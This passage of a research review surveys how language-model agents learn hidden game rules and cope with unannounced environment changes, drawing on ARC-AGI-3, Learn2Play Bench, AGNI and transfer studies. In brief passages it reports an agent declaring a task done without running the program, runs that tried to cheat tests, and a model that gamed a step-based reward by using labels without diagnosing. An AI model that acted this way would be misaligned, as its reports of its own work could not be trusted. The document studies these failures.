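Astra developed a similar method, though no harness required it. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had made up for the game. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's position, which way the player faced and that it was carrying nothing. Another listed, in order, which mechanisms to extend or retract.

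In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of the procedure matter. All four agents could run code. The first only had to keep a written description of the game, the second had to maintain a program of its rules, the third also had to simplify that program, and the fourth also received tools for exact replay. Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

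The version with replay scored highest in all four settings, though sometimes narrowly, and it used far more compute. A program without replay did not always help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept written notes scored higher at both effort levels than the one that had to maintain a program. Switching to a better model or raising its reasoning effort often made more difference than changing the procedure. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, written notes were enough to finish every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The replay version also finished every level at the next lower effort setting.

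The procedure may therefore matter most when a model would otherwise draw careless conclusions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined such mistakes in 160 recorded games. According to Rodionov's summary, some agents noticed what an action did but inferred the wrong general rule from it. Others assumed the game worked like one they already knew, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped later.

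Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games in the official harness. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in NVIDIA's own agent system, against about 30% for the model alone. All these scores are for public games, which anyone building a harness can study.

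The foundation's early tests show why that matters. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's scores are better evidence of general ability, because they come from hidden games and its harness used only memory features that OpenAI offers for any task.

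### Hidden rules that contradict common sense

A model may do well in a new game because its rules resemble rules the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Learn2Play Bench* with 20 text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard doesn't help.

The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and plays each game five times, or ten if the game is especially hard. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. The table shows scores on a common scale. "Best" is the highest score in a series of attempts, averaged over series and games, and "gain" is the difference between the last few attempts and the first few:

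| Player | Best | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Five best humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The best human reached a higher peak than any model, but Opus 5.5 had a higher average and a slightly larger gain. The models in this table used a harness with file and coding tools.

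Li and colleagues also ran Opus 5 in simpler harnesses. Its score fell by 5.1 points over the series when it kept no memory of earlier attempts, and rose by 11.4 points when its prompt included the full record of them. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned while playing. This is some of the clearest evidence that language-model agents can learn unfamiliar rules during use.

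Giving the agent the full record of its experience sometimes worked better than giving it a summary. With another model, Kimi K3, the full record worked better than all four methods that condensed experience into lessons, prompts or workflows. A summary can preserve a mistake after the evidence against it is gone. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

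Some agents found a strategy that partly worked and stopped looking for a better one. Others learned a rule but used it badly. For example, an agent in a haunted inn discovered which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled them without planning ahead and had no safe room for a later arrival. Weaker models also changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell which change had caused the result.

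### Did the models practise on similar games?

Hidden games prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test.

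The foundation cites a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 as evidence. The model used the benchmark's number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never mentioned the code or named the benchmark. This suggests that such puzzles were common in the model's training data, though it doesn't show whether anyone generated them on purpose.

Training on generated puzzles is a form of training over rule variants. If OpenAI trained Astra on many invented games, Astra's result would be partly due to training that covered similar rules. If it did not, the result would be stronger evidence that an agent can handle rules without practising on similar ones. Developers do not fully disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

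The contest leaves the same question open. ARC Prize (2026) describes Tufa Labs' leading entry at the end of June. It used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python. The team credited its progress to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-made tools made the agent worse. Neither this account nor Faisal's report on the final results mentions training on generated games. The winning entries are open source, but the code alone would not show what a ready-made base model had been trained on.

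Training can also teach an agent to infer rules. XLand's Adaptive Agent learned to experiment by practising on a vast number of generated tasks, and practice on invented puzzle games could teach a language model the same habit. Astra clearly worked out something during play, because at maximum effort it scored 36 points higher when it kept its earlier reasoning. But that reasoning contained plans as well as rules, and the comparison doesn't show where the model learned to reason about such games. To find out, a developer could train two copies of one model, include generated games in only one copy's training, and test both on the hidden set.

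### What the test games make easy

In these games, a mistake sets the player back a few moves. The player can restart a failed level and can sometimes undo a move, so experimenting is usually a good idea. The XLand agent that jumped into a chasm could not get back out, and a robot or a financial agent may also be unable to reverse a mistake. The games also pause while the agent thinks.

Their rules are fixed within a level, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. Replay depends on the rules staying fixed. If a door that always stayed open starts to close, the old records contradict the new ones, and no program with a single permanent rule for the door can fit them all. The agent has to decide that some of its evidence is out of date, or write a program that changes the rule at a certain time. After one surprise, it can't tell whether the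 rule has changed or always had a hidden condition.

The foundation also rejected games that too few people could solve, and aimed for games that take about 20 minutes at most. This removes rules that people would struggle to discover, though real software faults can be that hard to work out.

An unfamiliar game without instructions makes it obvious that the player has to discover the rules. Learn2Play Bench provides a similar cue by letting the agent play the same game repeatedly for a score. When familiar software changes without notice, an agent has no such cue and may never start experimenting.

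## Do language-model agents adapt when a familiar environment changes without notice?

Software often changes without warning. An update renames an option, an administrator withdraws a permission, or a program starts saving its files in another format. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how language-model agents cope with such changes. The agents work in a terminal, where they type commands to handle files, install software or run other programs.

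### Breaking one assumption at a time

A successful solution usually relies on things that the instructions never promised, such as a writable folder or an installed command. Singh and colleagues built a pipeline called AGNI that finds such assumptions and breaks them. The language model GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. GPT-5.5 tries an existing task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
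2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what the solutions took for granted.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it may do or how the system responds to commands.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a new solution for it. The goal stays the same, and nothing tells the agent about the change.
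5. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the new solution passes the task's tests, the old solution fails them, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts.

GPT-5.5 also reads the fresh attempts. It rejects the task if any run succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat the tests.

In one task, the agent must start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. The usual solution starts the server with `nohup`, a standard command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a fake `nohup` that the system finds before the real one and that does not start the server. Starting the server without `nohup` still works.

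GPT-5.4-mini got the error "Operation not permitted" in two runs. In one, the agent read the log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle, started the server without it and passed all three tests. In the other, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and failed all three.

AGNI's checks ensure that every change breaks a known solution, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary software update would stop an agent. The checks also exclude any change that GPT-5.5 could never overcome. GPT-5.5 itself rated how plausible the changes were, and gave 72% of them at least four out of five.

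### Seven models on changed tasks

The main test set has 140 tasks, each in an original and a changed version. Singh and colleagues also made changed versions of tasks from two other collections, TB-Lite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2. They ran seven models five times on each version. The table shows the percentage of successful runs. "Share kept" is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on the originals:

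| Model | Main set, original | Main set, changed | Share kept | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 77% | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 66% | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 81% | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 83% | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 37% | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49% | 40.0 | 16.6 |
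| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 37% | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63% | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. On TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6%. But the models differed widely, and their scores on the original tasks poorly predicted their scores on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original main set but trailed it by twelve on the changed one.

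More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the largest share of its success with its reasoning mode switched off.

We can't assign these results to the four cases of change without knowing what the models were trained on. The fake `nohup` may be routine for a model whose training included many broken commands.

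The results are also becoming dated. The study's newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and it included no Claude or Gemini models. It therefore does not show how well GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, would handle a fake `nohup`.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To separate the difficulty of finding a change from the difficulty of handling it, Singh and colleagues ran the changed tasks again with a note. The note described exactly what was unusual about the environment but gave no advice on what to do about it. They then calculated how much of the lost performance the note recovered:

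$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{disclosed}}-P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{changed}}}$$

Each $P$ is a success rate. On the main set, $\rho$ averaged 71.7% and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, but in these tasks, not knowing this accounted for most of the drop in success.

That does not mean the agents overlooked the change, since the note gave them the diagnosis as well as the warning. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label how far each run got. An agent "recognized" the change if it treated some result as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and "revised" if a new method got past the obstacle. The table compares two models on the changed main set:

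| Percentage of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised its method successfully | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Repeated a failed method at least once | 9.8 | 40.7 |

The two models recognized changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 often failed to work out the cause. Diagnosis also seems to matter for completing the task. When Grok-4.20 got past an obstacle after diagnosing it, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it got past an obstacle without diagnosing it. The other six models showed the same pattern.

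GPT-5.5 had a different weakness, which was that it never recognized the change in 19.4% of runs. When it did recognize a change, it nearly always found a way around it. Since it failed only 25.5% of runs overall, most of its failures probably began with a missed change. In one task, a hidden setting prevented a finished program from starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 built the program, checked that the file existed and declared success without ever running it. In another, it started the program, saw the error and fixed the cause.

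Changes that produce no error message can be especially hard to spot. In one task, the agent must count the log-file lines that contain words such as ERROR. AGNI saved the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search reports a count of zero. GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious but repeated similar searches and concluded that the words were absent. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model overall, inspected the raw bytes in one of its runs and got the right counts.

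*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested how agents that use software tools handle missing, redundant and incorrect information at four points in their work. These agents also rarely questioned the altered inputs, and they often passed errors along without checking them.

### Hidden rules that change midway

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on unannounced changes in a more artificial setting. Agents saw a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and chose one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determined the best action, and agents could test as many cases of their own as they liked before deciding. Partway through, the rule stopped using one number, started using another, and reversed the effect of a third.

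The agents knew the four general forms a rule could take, but not which form applied or that it might change. They could discover the change by testing more cases or noticing that their scores had dropped. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9, the two highest scores among eight models.

When Wang and colleagues removed the rule change, scores rose by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-6 Sol's score barely moved, so most of its errors came from failing to learn the rule fully. The weakest models also gained almost nothing, probably because they had learned too little of the old rule for its replacement to matter.

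Models that tested more cases did not always score higher. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tested an average of 113 different cases per series and scored 52.9, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tested 88. The ability to say what had changed tracked scores more closely, and the four highest-scoring models ranked in the same order on that ability as on score.

### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to create training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times and shifts it toward the more successful attempts. Each training set had 8,000 tasks. One set contained only ordinary tasks. Another contained half ordinary tasks and half changed versions of different tasks. A third, "paired" set contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

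The table shows success on the main test set, in percent. ECHO is another training method, which also teaches the model to predict the terminal's output:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38% |
| GRPO, half changed, unpaired | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49% |
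| GRPO, half changed, paired | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap in success between original and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points because the model got better at the original tasks. Its success rate on changed tasks was about a fifth of its rate on the original tasks both before and after training, so it was just as fragile as before when tasks changed.

Adding changed tasks to training raised success on the changed test tasks from 11.1% to 27.6% without lowering success on the original ones, and pairing raised it a little further. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 24.6% after ordinary training and 35.5% after paired training.

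The benefit was much smaller in absolute terms on TB-Lite, a collection that supplied no training tasks. Qwen3-8B's success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% to 4.1% with unpaired training and to 5.0% with paired training. Success remained low partly because these tasks are hard for small models even when nothing changes. Qwen3-14B, for instance, solved only 17.2% of the original tasks after ordinary training.

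Without training on any changed tasks, ECHO brought success on them to 26.3%, almost as high as GRPO did after training on 4,000 of them. A model that has learned to predict what a command will print may be better at detecting when something is wrong. Singh and colleagues did not report what happens when ECHO also trains on changed tasks, which would be a natural next experiment.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, tested language-model agents on small puzzle games, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's chance of solving a puzzle in one try from 16.3% to 25.6%. But its chance of at least one success in eight tries fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, because the model had settled on fewer ways of playing. An agent with fewer ways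 of playing also has fewer alternatives when its usual method stops working.

Chen and colleagues then added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the model's input and taught it to predict the next state before reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose to 59.8% with one try and 69.5% with eight. With the coordinates alone, it was 52.7% and 53.9%, so learning to predict mainly helped the model keep several approaches available. The researchers did not change the games' rules after training, so this is only indirect evidence about adaptation.

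### Teaching the steps of adaptation

Singh and colleagues also tried to teach adaptation more directly by asking the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction after paired training raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training a fresh model with the instruction from the start raised it to 37.9% and raised success on the original tasks to 64.3%.

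Rewarding the steps worked less well. In one version, the model earned a bonus for trying a new fix after a failure, provided it had first labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. The model learned to use the labels without getting better at finding the cause of a failure. It diagnosed or revised after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%, and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%.

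### New tasks or new kinds of change?

The training experiment shows that practice with changed environments can transfer to tasks the model has never seen, but it does not show transfer to new kinds of change, because AGNI produced the training and test changes with the same procedure and in the same four broad categories. Its instructions to GPT-5.5 include ten example patterns written by people, such as decoy files, missing tools and altered permissions. GPT-5.5 was free to propose others, but the examples could have influenced both sets of changes.

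Singh and colleagues held out tasks rather than kinds of change, and they report no results by kind. A model that learned from a blocked download command in training might do well on the fake `nohup` because it is another blocked command. A test of whether training helps with a new kind of change would remove every change of that kind from training, such as all altered text encodings, and then measure success on those changes alone. AgentRobustBench came closer to this by leaving runtime errors out of training, and the training still helped a little with those errors.

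In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues kept the test changes out of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools for simple map queries and calculations, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example solutions. For testing, they gave some tools meaningless names, such as `Tool_2A3D`. They also changed one calculation tool to multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and updated its description to match. In other tests, a tool returned nothing, or the agent had to use two familiar tools in the opposite order.

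Agents from both kinds of training did worse after the changes. Those trained by imitation relied too heavily on memorized tool names. Those trained by reinforcement learning understood the descriptions better but had trouble recognizing when a task had become impossible.

The agents had trained with tools that never changed, so the experiment tests their response to unfamiliar changes but does not show whether varied training would have helped. Lv and colleagues propose adding unusual tool responses and altered names to the training examples, and report that this reduces the drop in performance. However, these additions resemble some of the test changes, so the training still relies on variations the designer chose in advance.

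### Training in one environment and testing in another

Moving an agent to a different environment is a harder test, because the observations, actions and goal may all change at once. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a small grid world (BabyAI).

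Training raised the 7B model's score by about 41 points on average in the environment where it practised, but by only 3.4 points in other environments. For the 3B model, the gains were about 51 and 3.3 points. Transfer worked best between similar environments. The 7B model's score in the shop rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after training on SearchQA, where it had learned to write better search queries and pick out the relevant results.

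Training sometimes hurt performance. After the 7B model trained in BabyAI, its score in the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step, and then struggled to produce valid actions without one. Because BabyAI always supplied the list, training never penalized this dependence.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's score in the shop from 15.3 to 28.4. A single transfer result for one model is therefore weak evidence about an environment's value for training.

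Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, obtained worse results with Llama-3.1-8B. They took two versions of the model that already had some agent training and trained each further in a single environment. Success in another environment fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Training on household chores, for example, reduced one version's success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Some of this decline may be forgetting, since both versions had already practised in the shop.

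Training on Sokoban preserved more ability in other environments than training on household chores, which are more realistic. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their general ability if they train in environments with long descriptions and long plans, but this conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four environments.

They tested the part about long descriptions by adding irrelevant text to half of the practice runs. In a household task, for example, the agent might read that a monitor in the room was showing a particular shopping page. The extra text did not change which actions were right. This is domain randomization applied to text.

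Adding the irrelevant text during training helped in all six comparisons. Based on the published success rates, combined success in the other environments was 6% to 33% higher than after the same training without the extra text. (The paper reports larger gains for one of the two starting models, but they do not match its own success rates.) Varying something irrelevant gave some protection in environments whose rules had not been varied in training, but in 14 of 15 individual results the model still did worse than it had before the additional training.

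### Practice in fictional worlds

A training environment can teach something useful even if it looks very different from the real task. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer questions by searching through articles about invented people. Code generated everything from fixed rules and templates, without a language model. A typical question is "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", so the agent has to search for one person after another.

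The trained models improved on all six tests with mostly real-world questions and articles. Scores on these tests measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, an established set of questions that require several facts, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a newer and harder set.

Part of such a gain could come from learning to operate the search tool. A comparison with training on the same number of real questions is more informative, because both groups of models learned to use the tool. Training on real questions led to higher scores on three older tests based on the same edition of Wikipedia as the training questions. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, averaged 56.7 after training on real questions and 52.2 after the other training. On newer tests, the advantage of real questions shrank for all four models and disappeared for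 the two Qwen models.

Two tests contain the same questions, but one uses real names and facts and the other uses invented ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about eight points higher on the real version because it could fall back on remembered facts. Training on real questions widened this gap to 11 points, while training in fictional worlds removed it. This suggests that the model learned to look things up when remembered facts were useless in training.

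These tests used new facts and writing but largely the same rules. In both settings, the agent sent a query, received a few passages and earned a score for its final answer. The experiment shows that a search method can transfer to new content, but it did not include a search tool whose behavior changed.

Kabra and colleagues also found that more variety in the questions could hurt performance. They added conditions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" Some of the conditions were so rare that the agent could find the right article by searching for the entire question. The agent stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions, where this shortcut seldom works.
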